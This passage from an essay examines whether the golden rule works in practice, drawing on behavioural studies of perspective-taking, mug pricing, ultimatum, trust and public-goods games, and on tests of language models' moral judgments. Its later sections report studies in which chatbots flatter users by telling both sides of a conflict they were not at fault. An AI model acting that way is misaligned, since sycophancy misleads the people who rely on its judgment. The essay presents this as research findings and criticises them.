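Acts that affect several people raise more difficulties. Suppose a new rota gets an 8 from one employee and a 3 from another. The average is 5.5, so it passes. But suppose the first employee rarely gives anything below 5, and her 8 means about what other people mean by 6. The average is then 4.5 and the rota fails. To decide whether to adjust her rating, we have to know how her acceptance compares with her colleague's, which is the interpersonal comparison that Arrow at first refused to make.

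The manager could give all the ratings herself by imagining being in each employee's place. The ratings would then come from one person, but she would still be assuming that a one-point difference on her scale means the same difference in acceptance in each place. Requiring a yes from everyone avoids comparing ratings across places, but it gives each person a veto.

### Imagining and asking

Someone who has settled all six choices can still give the wrong answer if she misjudges what the recipient's position is like. Most people expect that imagining themselves in that position will help. In *Perspective Mistaking*, Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018) gave 336 people a description of one of eight tests of understanding others. About 68% predicted that participants told to put themselves in the other person's position would do better than participants not told to, and 16% predicted that they would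 do worse.

Eyal and her colleagues then ran 25 experiments. In the first 15, participants judged strangers, for example by naming the emotion in a face or saying whether a smile was genuine. In the next nine, they predicted another person's tastes or opinions, often those of a romantic partner. One of these had business students act out a performance review and guess how the other person rated the chance of a promotion. Across all 25 experiments, telling people to imagine themselves in the other person's place made them slightly less accurate, by about 0.23 standard deviations.

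The last experiment also tested asking people directly instead of imagining their perspective. In each of 104 couples, one partner predicted how strongly the other would agree with 20 statements, such as "I would like to spend a year in London or Paris". Some predictors first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were that partner. Others spent five minutes asking their partner about the statements.

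| How the predictor prepared | Average error on a 7-point scale | Exactly right, out of 20 | Predictor's own estimate of that number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any method they liked | 1.46 | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagined being the partner | 1.71 | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asked about half the statements (two groups) | 1.15 and 1.21 | 7.4 and 6.4 | 14.5 and 13.5 |
| Asked about all the statements | 0.88 | 8.6 | 14.8 |

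Asking improved accuracy only on the statements the couple had discussed. Surprisingly, people's confidence was much the same whichever method they used. A manager who has carefully imagined her colleague's Saturday may therefore feel as sure of her answer as one who has asked him about it.

These results don't show that role reversal is useless, because the people who received no special instruction were also trying to predict somebody's views. The comparison was between two ways of thinking about another person. A manager who would otherwise not have thought about her colleague could still benefit from imagining herself in his place. Eyal and colleagues also found that the instruction made people less likely to assume that others shared their knowledge. The results are better evidence for the first step of Gensler's routine, finding out the facts, than against the second, imagining oneself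 in the other person's place.

Learning what one person thinks doesn't necessarily help someone predict what another thinks. In *Feedback on Mental State Inferences Improves Accuracy and Awareness*, Payne, Bird and Catmur (2025) showed participants one opinion held by a real person and asked them to predict another. In one experiment (90 participants), feedback about a particular person improved predictions about that person, whether or not the participant shared that person's views. In another (142 participants), feedback about some members of a group did not improve predictions about other members. By the same reasoning, a manager who learns how one parent feels about weekends shouldn't assume she knows how other parents feel about them.

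### What would you sell the mug for?

People can also be wrong about what they would accept in another position, which is more damaging to the golden-rule test. In *Egocentric Empathy Gaps Between Owners and Buyers* (2000), Van Boven, Dunning and Loewenstein gave coffee mugs to about half of 61 students. On average, the owners wanted at least $5.40 for a mug, while the others would pay at most $1.56. Psychologists call this tendency to value something more because one owns it the endowment effect.

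Each side then predicted the other's price. Owners thought buyers would pay $2.93, and buyers thought owners would want $4.06. Both groups realized that the other side's price would differ from their own, but their predictions moved only about two-thirds of the way from their own price to the other side's. In a second study, half the participants could earn $2 for an accurate prediction. Their average error was $1.87, compared with $2.28 for the rest, but the difference was not significant.

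In a later study, 11 students who were trying to buy mugs for a client said they would charge an average of $5.45 if they were owners, but the real owners wanted $7.38. In this very simple case of role reversal, the students underestimated how much they would mind giving up a mug if they owned one. When Van Boven and colleagues gave other students their own mugs before asking the same question, the imagined price rose from $5.06 to $5.91.

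A manager who won't lose her own Saturday might make the same mistake and accept too readily. Her colleague might then think her callous when she has only misjudged how she would feel. In the mug experiments, people whose deals fell through thought the other person's greed was a more likely explanation than the effect of owning or not owning a mug. Dunning, Van Boven and Loewenstein (2001) argue in *Egocentric empathy gaps in social interaction and exchange* that such misunderstandings can lead to enmity and perceptions of unfairness.

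Being in the same position as someone does not guarantee an accurate prediction of what they would accept. Didem Kurt and Jeffrey Inman found that owners mispredicted other owners' prices and buyers mispredicted other buyers' prices, according to PsyPost's *the housing market consumers struggle to get the price right* (2013).

The price people put on a mug depends on the procedure and the trading partner as well as on the mug, so it would be unwise to treat the size of the mug gap as a fact about human nature. The forum post *Is the Endowment Effect Real?* reproduces the abstract of a study in which the gap appeared under the usual experimental procedures but not under a full set of controls against misunderstanding. *Empathy for the Partner Eliminates the Endowment Effect* (2024) reports that the gap disappears when people feel empathy for the person they are trading with. There is no reason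 to think that ratings of a weekend shift would be more stable.

### Reasons to exaggerate

The errors so far have been honest, but an actor who wants a verdict of "fair" has a reason to overstate what she would accept. If the manager's honest rating is 3 and the pass mark is 5, she can say 6 and keep her rota. She risks nothing by exaggerating, because nobody will make her work the shift. If the colleague's answer counts, he has a reason to understate what he would accept and can say 0.

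The mug experiments dealt with this by making the answers binding. Students marked whether they would trade at each price from $0 to $10, and the experimenter then drew one price at random and carried out their choices, so it was in their interest to answer truthfully. Suppose an owner would sell for as little as $5. If she claims that she wouldn't take less than $7 and the draw is $6, she keeps a mug she would rather have sold. If she claims that she would take $3 and the draw is $4, she has to sell for less than the mug is worth to her.

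A similar method could make the manager more honest. Suppose she would want $150 to give up a Saturday but says she would do it for $130, the bonus on offer. Let q be the chance that she then has to work the shift herself for $130. Working it would leave her $20 worse off, so the lie costs her 20q dollars on average. If being able to call her decision fair is worth $5 to her, she does better by lying whenever q is below 1/4.

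But the draw can only make her work the shift as herself. It can't give her two small children, so it tests her answer to the literal golden rule, not to the question with the same-situation clause. This is easier in games, where experimenters can make people play both roles for real money and control most of the differences between the roles. Outside the laboratory, a neutral third party has less reason to exaggerate than the manager or her colleague, but probably knows less about both of them.

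### The cost of working it out

Considering everyone affected also takes time. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, estimates how the number of steps in applying the golden rule grows with the number of possible acts (n), the number of preferences each person has (p) and the number of other people (o).

| Version of the rule | What the actor does | Steps in the worst case |
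|---|---|---|
| Own preferences | Checks each act against her own preferences | Proportional to n × p |
| Others' preferences | Checks each act against everyone else's preferences | Proportional to n × p × o |
| Recursive | Applies the rule to others in the way she would want them to apply it to her | No general figure |

With two possible acts and five preferences each, the manager needs 10 checks to consult her own preferences and 80 to consult those of eight other people on her team. Consulting a world population of 8 billion would take 80 billion checks.

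A computer can manage even 80 billion simple steps, and the number grows only in proportion to the number of people. Gathering the information is much harder. The manager knows her own preferences without asking anyone, but to consult other people's, she has to know how each act affects them. Stenseke assumes that she knows this perfectly. In the experiment with couples, predictors had about five minutes to ask about 20 opinions, or 15 seconds for each. At that speed, one interviewer working without a break would need about 19,000 years to ask 8 billion people about five preferences each.

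The version that needs little information is essentially the literal golden rule, so it has the same faults. The golden-rule test with both of Gensler's clauses needs much the same information as the version based on others' preferences, even though the actor makes the final judgement herself.

Stenseke gives no figure for the recursive version because it depends on how people think and what they expect of each other. A completely selfish person who expects everyone else to be selfish can apply it very quickly, because he wouldn't expect help from others and so doesn't help them. Someone who wants others to consider her duties, feelings and reasons has to consider theirs, and a complete analysis would require a computational description of an adult human being.

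The work also multiplies if people try to predict one another's predictions, as when the manager wonders what her colleague thinks she expects him to say. In one formal model that Stenseke describes, considering four possible versions of the other person at each of four levels of prediction means solving 256 planning problems, each already very hard. There may be little point in going that far, because in some of the games researchers have tested, including rock-paper-scissors, computer agents gained no notable advantage from reasoning beyond the second level.

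There may be too many possible acts to test, even if the manager consults only herself. Stenseke compares this kind of problem to choosing the best salad from a bar with 30 ingredients, which allows more than a billion combinations. If each "act" is a complete rota that assigns one of eight people to each Saturday of the year, there are 8⁵² possibilities, a number with 47 digits. The manager can avoid this problem by testing only the few rotas that someone has proposed, but her rating of each one will then depend partly on which alternatives people happened to think of.

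## Do people accept the treatment they give to others?

The manager never has to work her colleague's shift, but players in a laboratory game can swap roles with real money at stake. The usual choice is the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money. Both get their shares if the responder accepts, and neither gets anything if the responder refuses.

Costa-Gomes and colleagues used this game to study role-reversal consistency. They call a player consistent if, as a responder, she always accepts the amount she offered as a proposer. They recruited 300 students at a British university, none of them studying economics.

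### Splitting £7

In each session, 30 students formed three groups of ten. Everyone played both proposer and responder, each time against a different group, and nobody knew during the first role that they would later play the other. Each proposer chose one offer, which went to ten responders, so each responder answered ten offers. Two randomly chosen results in each role counted for real money.

The sum was £7 and offers had to be in whole pounds, so an even split was impossible. With £8, many people would probably have offered £4 and accepted £4 just because half is the obvious amount, and they would all have counted as consistent.

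Half of the students, 150 in all, responded to actual offers. They had offered £3.29 on average as proposers. Costa-Gomes and colleagues could not classify 22 of them, who never received an offer equal to their own. Of the other 128, 119 (93.0%) accepted an offer equal to their own every time they received one.

The figure is less impressive than it looks, because 123 of the 128 had offered £3 or £4, which nearly everybody accepts. People who had offered £2 or less were the most likely to refuse a matching offer, but only 4 of those 15 received one. If the other 11 had received one and all refused, the rate would have been about 86% (119 of 139).

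### Deciding in advance

The remaining 150 students said whether they would accept each possible offer, from £0 to £7, before learning which offers they had received. This approach, which economists call the strategy method, tests whether each student would accept an offer equal to their own, however unusual it was. In this group, 72.7% would, which brings the overall figure to 82.0% (228 of 278).

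Costa-Gomes and colleagues suggest that people follow the golden rule less when others cannot immediately see what they do. The University of York's *Follow the Golden Rule* (2019), a summary for general readers, gives the same explanation. But the students who decided in advance also made more low offers, with 35 of them offering £2 or less, compared with 15 in the other half.

They also had more chances to be inconsistent, because they gave a separate set of answers for each of ten proposers and a single refusal of their own amount was enough to count. If we allow up to three refusals, the share who were consistent rises to 82.0%. Among students who always gave the same answer to the same amount, it was 92.4%, compared with 100% of such students in the half that answered actual offers. Some difference remains, but much of the original gap seems to come from people who were undecided about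 borderline offers.

An earlier experiment gave a similar result. Werner Güth, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze, who introduced the ultimatum game in 1982, had 37 people write down what they would demand in each role. Fifteen would have accepted what they offered but no less, 17 would have accepted less, and 5 would have refused their own offer. By Costa-Gomes and colleagues' definition, 32 of the 37 (86.5%) were consistent.

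### Strategy and projection

A player can be consistent without caring about fairness. Suppose she would refuse £3 but accept £4, and assumes that everyone else is the same. She offers £4 because she thinks an offer of £3 would be refused, leaving her with nothing. As a responder, she then accepts £4 and passes the test, though she was only trying to make money. Her assumption is an example of projection bias, the tendency to expect other people to think and act like oneself.

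To check for this, Costa-Gomes and colleagues asked each proposer how likely responders were to accept each amount, and paid more for accurate answers. They then worked out which offer should have seemed most profitable to that proposer. The averages for students who answered actual offers and had proposed first illustrate the calculation:

| Offer | Proposers' estimate of acceptance | Expected earnings | Actual acceptance | Actual earnings |
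|---|---|---|---|---|
| £2 | 28% | £1.42 | 40% | £2.00 |
| £3 | 62% | £2.47 | 88% | £3.53 |
| £4 | 87% | £2.60 | 96% | £2.89 |
| £5 | 94% | £1.88 | 100% | £2.00 |

On these estimates, a proposer would earn the most by offering £4, but offering £3 was actually more profitable because responders were less demanding than proposers feared.

Students who made the offer that seemed most profitable to them were about 8 percentage points more likely to be consistent, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Costa-Gomes and colleagues conclude that strategic offers do not explain the high rate of consistency. They are probably right, but strategy may explain a little of it.

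They also found what they call mild evidence of projection. On average, a student's estimate of the chance of acceptance rose by 30 percentage points at the lowest amount that student would accept, compared with 16 points at the step below and 20 at the step above. Students may have used their own limits as a guide to other people's, much as the mug owners did when they predicted what buyers would pay. But actual acceptance also rose most steeply between £2 and £3, where many students had their own limit, so accurate guesses would have shown some of the same pattern.

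Consistent students earned more than inconsistent ones, averaging £6.38 compared with £5.77 for one decision in each role. Among those who decided in advance, the averages were £5.93 and £4.95. This is unsurprising, because an inconsistent player either makes offers so low that other people refuse them too, or turns down offers that would have earned her money.

### Passing with any offer

Role-reversal consistency has a serious weakness as a measure of fairness, because someone who would accept £0 passes whatever she offers. Costa-Gomes and colleagues acknowledge that a player who cares only about her own earnings would never fail. Three imaginary players show how misleading this can be:

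| Player | Amount offered | Lowest amount accepted | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egoist | £0 | £0 | Yes |
| Easy-going player | £3 | £2 | Yes |
| Proud player | £3 | £4 | No |

The test correctly detects the proud player's double standard. But she gives the other person £3, while the egoist passes the test and gives nothing. The egoist is like the unworldly debtor, whose indifference to being repaid did not help his creditor.

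Accepting an offer in this game is also not acceptance in the chess player's sense, since a responder who takes £1 may think the proposer behaved disgracefully and still prefer £1 to nothing. Refusing may not reflect a moral complaint either, because some people refuse low offers out of spite, to avoid ending up with less than the proposer.

A variant called the impunity game removes the second problem. If the responder refuses, she loses her share, but the proposer keeps his and never learns of the refusal, so refusing cannot satisfy spite. In *Moral preferences in ultimatum and impunity games*, Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara (2025) had 723 people recruited online play this game for 10 cents. The smallest share they would accept averaged 3.1 cents, compared with 4.0 in the ultimatum game. Many people will evidently give up a little money rather than accept treatment they dislike, though only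 a few cents were at stake here.

The economists Çelen, Schotter and Blanco separate blame from acceptance more directly. As Costa-Gomes and colleagues explain, their definition of kindness has the recipient ask what she would have done in the actor's place. If she would have been less kind, she cannot blame him. A responder who would have offered £3 can therefore blame a proposer for offering £1, even if she takes the money, but the egoist, who would have offered nothing, cannot. This deals with grudging acceptance, but it means that whether the same £1 offer is blameworthy depends on who receives it.

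### Other groups of players

Capraro and Rodriguez-Lara had 819 people play both roles of the ultimatum game with new partners. On average, people offered 4.82 cents out of 10 and would accept a minimum of 3.96. This fits with most people being willing to accept their own offer, but averages cannot show how many individuals would have done so.

A larger and more representative experiment is less encouraging. In *Being in Someone Else’s Shoes*, Maggioni and Rossignoli (2022) had 1,008 adults, representative of Italy's population, play both roles for 10 points. The average offer was 4.35, but the average minimum they would accept was 4.83. Some people must have demanded more than they gave, because if everyone had been willing to accept their own offer, the average minimum could not have exceeded the average offer. In the first game, 47% of the pairs got nothing.

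Half of the Italians proposed first, and the other half responded first. Those who had already been proposers demanded about 0.3 points less when they became responders. Those who had already been responders offered about 0.2 points more, but the journal version, *Putting Yourself in Someone Else's Shoes* (Maggioni and Rossignoli, 2026), describes the evidence for this as weak. Among the British students who decided in advance, those who had already proposed were also more willing to accept every amount, by between 3 and 17 percentage points, but experience as a responder made no clear difference to offers.

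Treating others a certain way thus seems to make people more lenient when they receive the same treatment. There is much less evidence that being on the receiving end makes people treat others better, which is the effect advocates of the golden rule would hope for.

These results leave uncertain what share of people outside student samples would accept the offers they make to others. Researchers could calculate it from *Twin-2K-500* (2025), an open dataset of more than 2,000 people's answers to over 500 questions. The dataset records how much of $5 each person would offer and whether they would accept each whole-dollar split, none of which is equal.

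### Both sides of a trust game

People might treat each other better if they knew they would be on both sides of an exchange. Burks, Carpenter and Verhoogen (2003), in *Playing both roles in the trust game*, tested this with 130 students at Middlebury College in Vermont. In the trust game, a sender has $10 and can pass any part of it to a stranger, called the returner. The experimenter triples the amount passed, and the returner decides how much to send back. If the sender passes $6, the returner receives $18, and the sender profits if more than a third of that comes back.

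Some students played only one role. Others played both, with different partners, and learned this either after they had sent their money or before.

| | One role | Both roles, told after sending | Both roles, told before sending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of students | 44 | 46 | 40 |
| Average sent | $6.50 | $6.52 | $4.73 |
| Average fraction returned | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.14 |

Burks and colleagues found that students who knew in advance that they would play both roles sent about $1.80 less. Students who played both roles also gave back much less, so trusting a stranger was profitable on average only when each person had one role. The researchers had expected playing both roles to bring the golden rule to mind and make people more trusting and generous.

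The researchers suggest that the students felt less responsible for one another. In the ordinary game, a returner who keeps everything may leave the sender with nothing. If everyone plays both roles, the sender has another chance to make money, so keeping everything seems less harsh. Comments that students wrote afterwards fit this explanation. A referee suggested another explanation, that playing both roles made the exchange feel like a competition, where it is fair to keep what one can.

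Students who played both roles may also have returned less because they had already sent away some of their own $10 and wanted to recover it, whereas returners who played only one role still had all of theirs. But this can't explain why the students who knew in advance that they would play both roles returned the least, since they had sent less. The lower-responsibility explanation doesn't predict that difference either, because both two-role groups knew that everyone had two roles by the time they returned money.

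This doesn't mean that the students would have failed the golden-rule test. Under the same-situation clause, a returner has to imagine being a sender who will also have a turn as returner. She might accept someone keeping the money in that case, but not if being the sender were her only chance to earn any. Actually giving everyone both roles changes the recipient's situation, which the imagined role reversal is supposed to keep the same.

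Later evidence supports the effect on returners. *Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011) combined results from 162 trust games with more than 23,000 participants and found that returners who played both roles sent back less. It did not list playing both roles among the main influences on how much senders sent.

Playing the returner in a trust game before playing the sender can increase trust. *Trust Can Be Learned* (Maggioni and Rossignoli, 2022) studied 671 Italian high-school students and found that those who had already been returners sent 36% of their points, compared with 31% for those who sent first. But the former returners had just seen how much a stranger trusted them, and the effect depended on how much they had received. They may have learned what to expect from other students without thinking about fairness.

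### Reminding people of the golden rule

Dal Bó and Dal Bó (2014), in *Do the Right Thing*, studied how people behaved after being shown the golden rule. In the experiment, 320 Berkeley students played 20 rounds of a public-goods game in pairs that were randomly rematched after each round. Each player started a round with 10 points and chose how many to put into a joint account. The experimenters multiplied the joint account by 1.4 and divided it equally, so each point contributed returned 0.7 points to each player. Both players ended up with 14 points if they contributed everything and 10 if they contributed nothing, but each could do better by contributing nothing.

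After round 10, each group of eight saw one of five messages. The golden-rule message defined a moral action as treating others as you would like them to treat you, and said this would mean contributing all 10 points. A utilitarian message gave the same advice but defined a moral action as one that maximizes everyone's total earnings. Another message suggested contributing all 10 points without giving a moral reason.

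| Message | Average contribution in round 10 | Average contribution in round 11 | Change in average from rounds 1–10 to rounds 11–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden rule | 1.11 | 4.38 | +0.01 |
| Utilitarian | 2.47 | 4.97 | +0.37 |
| Suggestion only | 1.77 | 3.70 | −0.84 |
| Blank | 1.64 | 2.18 | −0.82 |

(The fifth message, about game theory's assumption that people are selfish, left contributions almost unchanged in round 11.)

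Contributions nearly quadrupled after the golden-rule message, rising by about 3.3 points. Some of that increase had nothing to do with morality, since contributions also rose slightly after a blank screen and by about 1.9 points after the bare suggestion, but the golden-rule increase was significantly larger than either. The golden-rule message did no better than the utilitarian one, so there is no sign that role reversal is especially persuasive.

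The effect soon faded, and by the last few rounds contributions after the moral messages were no longer significantly higher than after the others. Dal Bó and Dal Bó suspected that willing contributors gave up when their partners contributed little, because withholding their own points was the only way to respond. So they ran the game again with 136 students, who could now pay a quarter of a point to take one point from their partner. Contributions rose by 3.1 points after the golden-rule message and were still 1.9 points above their round-10 level at the end. After a blank message, they ended slightly below that level.

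Two more experiments examined why the message worked. When students knew there was at most a 50% chance that any other player had seen it, contributions rose by only 1.5 points. But students who knew that their partner had seen a blank screen contributed 2.1 points more after reading the golden rule, compared with 0.3 points more after seeing a blank screen themselves. The message therefore made people more willing to contribute and led them to expect more from others. Because their contributions depended partly on what they expected others to do, their behavior looks more like reciprocity than the golden rule.

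### Consistent but not generous

Costa-Gomes and colleagues measured whether people would accept what they gave, Burks and colleagues measured how much people gave, and Dal Bó and Dal Bó measured how far a moral appeal could change that amount. The high rates of role-reversal consistency therefore do not conflict with the drop in trust or the short-lived effect of the message.

For example, a player in the public-goods game who contributes nothing and would accept the same from her partner already passes the golden-rule test. If the message persuades her to contribute all 10 points, she becomes much more generous but no more consistent. The message sets a higher standard than the test, because almost anyone would *like* their partner to contribute everything, even if they would accept less.

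People can become much less generous and still usually make offers they would accept themselves. In *Equal status in Ultimatum Games promotes rational sharing*, Han, Cao and colleagues (2018) had people play 70 rounds of an ultimatum game. In each round, everyone was both proposer and responder to four others, and chose an offer out of 100 and the lowest offer they would accept. In groups whose partners changed every round, the average offer fell from about 50 at the start to 13 over the last 35 rounds. Across the whole game, people in these groups offered more than their own minimum in 84% of their choices. With fixed partners, they did so in 76%.

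An offer of 13 was not necessarily unfair here, although it would look mean in an ordinary ultimatum game. If two players each offered the other 13 and both accepted, each kept 87 as proposer and received 13 as responder. Both ended up with 100, the same as if they had split everything in half.

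## Can language models tell whether an act passes the test?

The players in the laboratory games could show what they would accept because they had money at stake. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, has no money or free time to lose, so it can't accept or refuse the weekend shift. It might still help if it could predict what people would accept. In 2021, Izzidien and Stillwell tried to get such predictions from the statistics of ordinary English.

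The program takes a short sentence about one person doing something to another and rewrites it as a statement about being on the receiving end. "The man murdered the police officer" becomes "a man would ____ like to be murdered", and a language model called ALBERT fills in the blank. ALBERT was trained largely to guess hidden words, so it supplies whatever word best fits the text it has processed. Here it supplies "not", and the program classes the murder as unfair. If ALBERT had supplied "always" or "probably", the program would have classed the murder as fair.

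Izzidien and Stillwell also tried an older kind of model, the Universal Sentence Encoder, which converts any sentence into 512 numbers. Sentences that tend to appear in similar contexts get similar numbers. For "the man hurt the child", the program checks whether the sentence's numbers are closer to those for "the child would wish it continue" or "the child would wish it stop". It combines this result with the results from three similar pairs of phrases.

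### How well did it work?

Izzidien and Stillwell tested each method on 100 sentences they considered fair and 100 they considered unfair, using different lists for the two methods.

| Method | Fair sentences classed correctly | Unfair sentences classed correctly | Reported F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Sentence Encoder | 78 | 81 | 78.0 |
| ALBERT | 74 | 99 | 85.0 |

The F1 score combines precision and recall. With ALBERT, the program classed 75 sentences as fair and was right about 74 of them, a precision of 98.7%. It found 74 of the 100 fair sentences, a recall of 74%. F1 is twice the product of these figures divided by their sum:

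F1 = 2 × 0.987 × 0.74 / (0.987 + 0.74) ≈ 0.85

The same calculation for the Universal Sentence Encoder gives about 79, slightly more than the published 78.0. Both tests appear in the first version of the paper but not in the current one.

ALBERT's near-perfect result on unfair acts is less impressive than it looks, because it put a negative word in 125 of the 200 blanks. It answered that a student would not like to be promoted and that a president would not like to be remembered. It also got credit for "a female would not like to be started", which is nearly meaningless. A model that usually writes "not" in this kind of sentence will do well on unfair acts even if its answers have nothing to do with fairness.

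ALBERT filled in "never" in a sentence about a woman being happy to earn less than a man, which seems right. But it also filled in "never" in sentences about a woman or a man being happy to be paid at all, so its first answer may not have depended on the pay being unequal.

### Typical tastes

Even a perfect score would not show that ALBERT could apply the golden-rule test. The test depends on what a particular actor would accept, while ALBERT's answers reflect what people typically like, as far as text can show it. The sentences used to score ALBERT mention only a recipient, such as a prosecutor or a plumber. "A prosecutor would not like to be embraced" counted as a mistake, but a prosecutor's feelings about an embrace surely depend on who the other person is.

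Liking is also the wrong response to measure, because people can accept things they dislike. ALBERT "correctly" classed "a coach would not like to be beaten" as unfair. If this means that his team lost, the coach is like the chess player, who hates losing but has no complaint. The other list of unfair sentences includes "The man rejected the lady", although most people accept that someone they ask out may say no.

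The program also treats the object of the verb as the only person affected. "The lawyer bribed the judge" is on the unfair list, but a corrupt judge may welcome the money. The bribe wrongs the lawyer's opponent, who doesn't appear in the sentence. The fair list includes "The judge freed the prisoner", with no information about what the prisoner did. A guilty prisoner would also want to be freed, like the criminal in Kant's objection.

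Using typical tastes does have advantages. The masochist can't excuse himself by saying he enjoys pain, and the unworldly debtor can't excuse himself by saying he doesn't care about money, because most people dislike pain and want their money back. Everyone who enters the same sentence also gets the same verdict, which the familiar wording of the golden rule doesn't guarantee.

Izzidien and Stillwell hoped that the method would also avoid prejudices in the training text. They reasoned that people don't want to be victims of racism, even if some of the text praises racial discrimination. This is plausible for obvious cruelty, but the model has to learn from the same text what people want. If many writers describe women as content with low pay, the model may reproduce that view too. When Izzidien and Stillwell used another program that had to choose between "happy" and "sad", it chose "happy"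 for a woman being paid less than a man. They suspected the wording was at fault, and a different wording produced the answer they expected.

### Arresting a murderer

Izzidien and Stillwell handle a murderer's arrest the way they suggested handling the hacker's, by asking about the crime instead. ALBERT fills in "never" both for a murderer wishing to be arrested and for a murderer wishing to be murdered, and they use the answer about being murdered.

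To turn that answer into a verdict on the arrest, the program needs another rule, such as that the police may arrest people who do to others what they would not accept themselves. That may be a good rule, but it is a principle about punishment that didn't come from ALBERT. The program also has to treat "never" as a sign that the arrest is fair, although the same word counts against an act in an ordinary sentence. Somebody therefore has to tell the program which sentences are about justified punishment, and this is the knowledge of justice that Whately thought the golden rule presupposes.

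The remedy also infers the crime from the word for the person arrested. Given the sentence "The police arrested the baker", it would justify the arrest because no baker would like to be baked. It would also justify the arrest of an innocent man whom everyone calls "the hacker".

The judge who answered Kant's criminal did better by asking whether she would accept prison if she had committed his crime. The act being tested is then the punishment, and the crime is one of the circumstances. ALBERT's short sentences leave no room for such circumstances, but newer language models can read a long account of a dispute and give a verdict with reasons.

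### Telling the same story differently

A useful verdict should depend on what people did, not on how someone described it. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) tested this on GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B. They used 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a conflict and ask readers who was in the wrong. Each model could find the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one at fault, or decline to give a verdict.

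A fifth model rewrote the posts in several ways. Surface edits removed a sentence or changed a trivial detail, such as the weather. Point-of-view changes either retold the story in the third person, calling the narrator "the main person", or kept the first person but removed the forum's special vocabulary. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten posts and agreed that all preserved the central conflict.

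| Model | Verdicts changed by surface edits | Verdicts changed by point-of-view changes | Posts with differing verdicts in three identical runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 17.2% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 22.8% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 27.0% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.6% | 30.2% | 9.8% |
| All four | 7.5% | 24.3% | 8.3% |

Surface edits mattered little, since the models often gave different verdicts even when nothing had changed. Point-of-view changes had a much larger effect, and Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the models treat narrative perspective as morally relevant. But most of the effect may have another cause. The original posts were already in the first person, yet rewriting them in the first person still changed 21.3% of verdicts, compared with 27.3% for the third-person version. Much of the effect could come from removing the forum's vocabulary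 or from rewriting the whole post instead of one sentence.

The form of the request affected verdicts even more than how the story was told. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked for an explanation before the verdict, 22.8% of verdicts on the original posts changed. When they gave the models only the story, 55% changed, though another model inferred these verdicts from free-form answers. In the larger sample used for this comparison, the models blamed only the narrator in 38.2% of cases when asked for a verdict first, but in 9.2% when given no instructions. A manager who tells a chatbot about her difficult week might therefore get sympathy, but she might get blame if she asks it to rule on the same rota.

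Many of the unstable verdicts concerned cases that people would also find difficult. In one, a man asked his girlfriend whether she was sure she wanted caffeinated tea, because caffeine made her very anxious, and she felt judged. Three of the four models found no one at fault. When his account ended with a statement that he didn't think he had done anything wrong, instead of a question, three of the four blamed him. The statement may be a little irritating, but it comes after the conversation and can't make it less fair.

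### Taking both sides

The manager and her colleague might each ask a chatbot about the weekend shift. If it tells her she was right to assign it and tells him he was right to refuse, it can't serve as the third party Hobbes wanted for such disputes. Researchers call this tendency to agree with the user "sycophancy".

In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) presented 11 language models with moral conflicts, each described from both sides. In 48% of cases, the models told both the wronged person and the person at fault that they were not in the wrong.

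Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, repeated the test in May 2026 with newer models and 1,000 pairs of stories. In one pair, a 15-year-old narrator is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner, and the mother narrates the other version. The model had to say whether the narrator was at fault, without explaining its answer. They tested each model through its API (the connection that software developers use) and through the public chat website.

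| Model | Cleared both narrators, API | Cleared both narrators, chat website |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.1% | 20.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.1% | 38.3% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 20.4% | 44.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 82.3% | 43.0% |

Three of the models took both sides more often on the website, where most people use them, than through the API. Klem and Peters suggest that companies may instruct their public chatbots to be warmer, though their experiment couldn't test this. They also suggest that DeepSeek's opposite result may partly reflect a Chinese emphasis on social harmony. This explanation is not very convincing, since the same company runs both the website and the API. The results may also soon be out of date, because OpenAI replaced ChatGPT-5.3 as its default model while Klem and Peters were still collecting data.

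According to Klem and Peters, a model can favour both narrators only by making inconsistent moral judgments. This is too strong, because the model could not answer that nobody was at fault. A model that would blame neither the teenager nor the mother has to clear both of them. The forum's readers had blamed one side in these cases, but a model can disagree with them and still be consistent. Cases where the model would blame nobody probably inflate all the figures somewhat, but they can hardly explain a rate of 82%.

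There is some evidence that models do better if they work through a problem before answering. Wang, in *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, found that DeepSeek R1, which does this, sided with both narrators less often. But van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that four such models, including R1, still changed 19.4% of their verdicts when the form of the request changed.

### Exchanging the roles

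None of these experiments carries out the role reversal that the golden-rule test requires. They change who tells the story, or how, while the same people do the same things. The weekend shift shows the difference:

| Version of the story | Who assigns the shift | Who tells the story | What a consistent model should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | The manager | The manager | Give any verdict on the manager |
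| New point of view | The manager | An outsider | Give the same verdict on the manager |
| Other side | The manager | The colleague | Give the same verdict on the manager |
| Exchange of roles | The colleague, who is now in charge | The colleague | Give the colleague the verdict it gave the manager |

The last version must also put the manager in the rest of her colleague's situation, including having two small children. Otherwise the model would be judging a different case, and a different verdict might be right.

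Swapping the roles in a story can reveal a bias that changing the narrator would miss. Suppose a model excuses husbands for reading their wives' messages but never excuses wives for reading their husbands'. It could give the same verdict on a husband whether he, his wife or a neighbour told the story. The bias would appear only when the roles were swapped, so that the wife read the messages and the husband objected.

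Passing this test would show only that a model treats similar cases alike, as universalizability requires. It would not show whether the manager is willing to work the shift in her colleague's place. The model could try to predict her answer, and researchers could compare the prediction with what she said. But if she is available, it would be simpler for the model to give her the relevant facts and ask her.

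### Stable and correct verdicts

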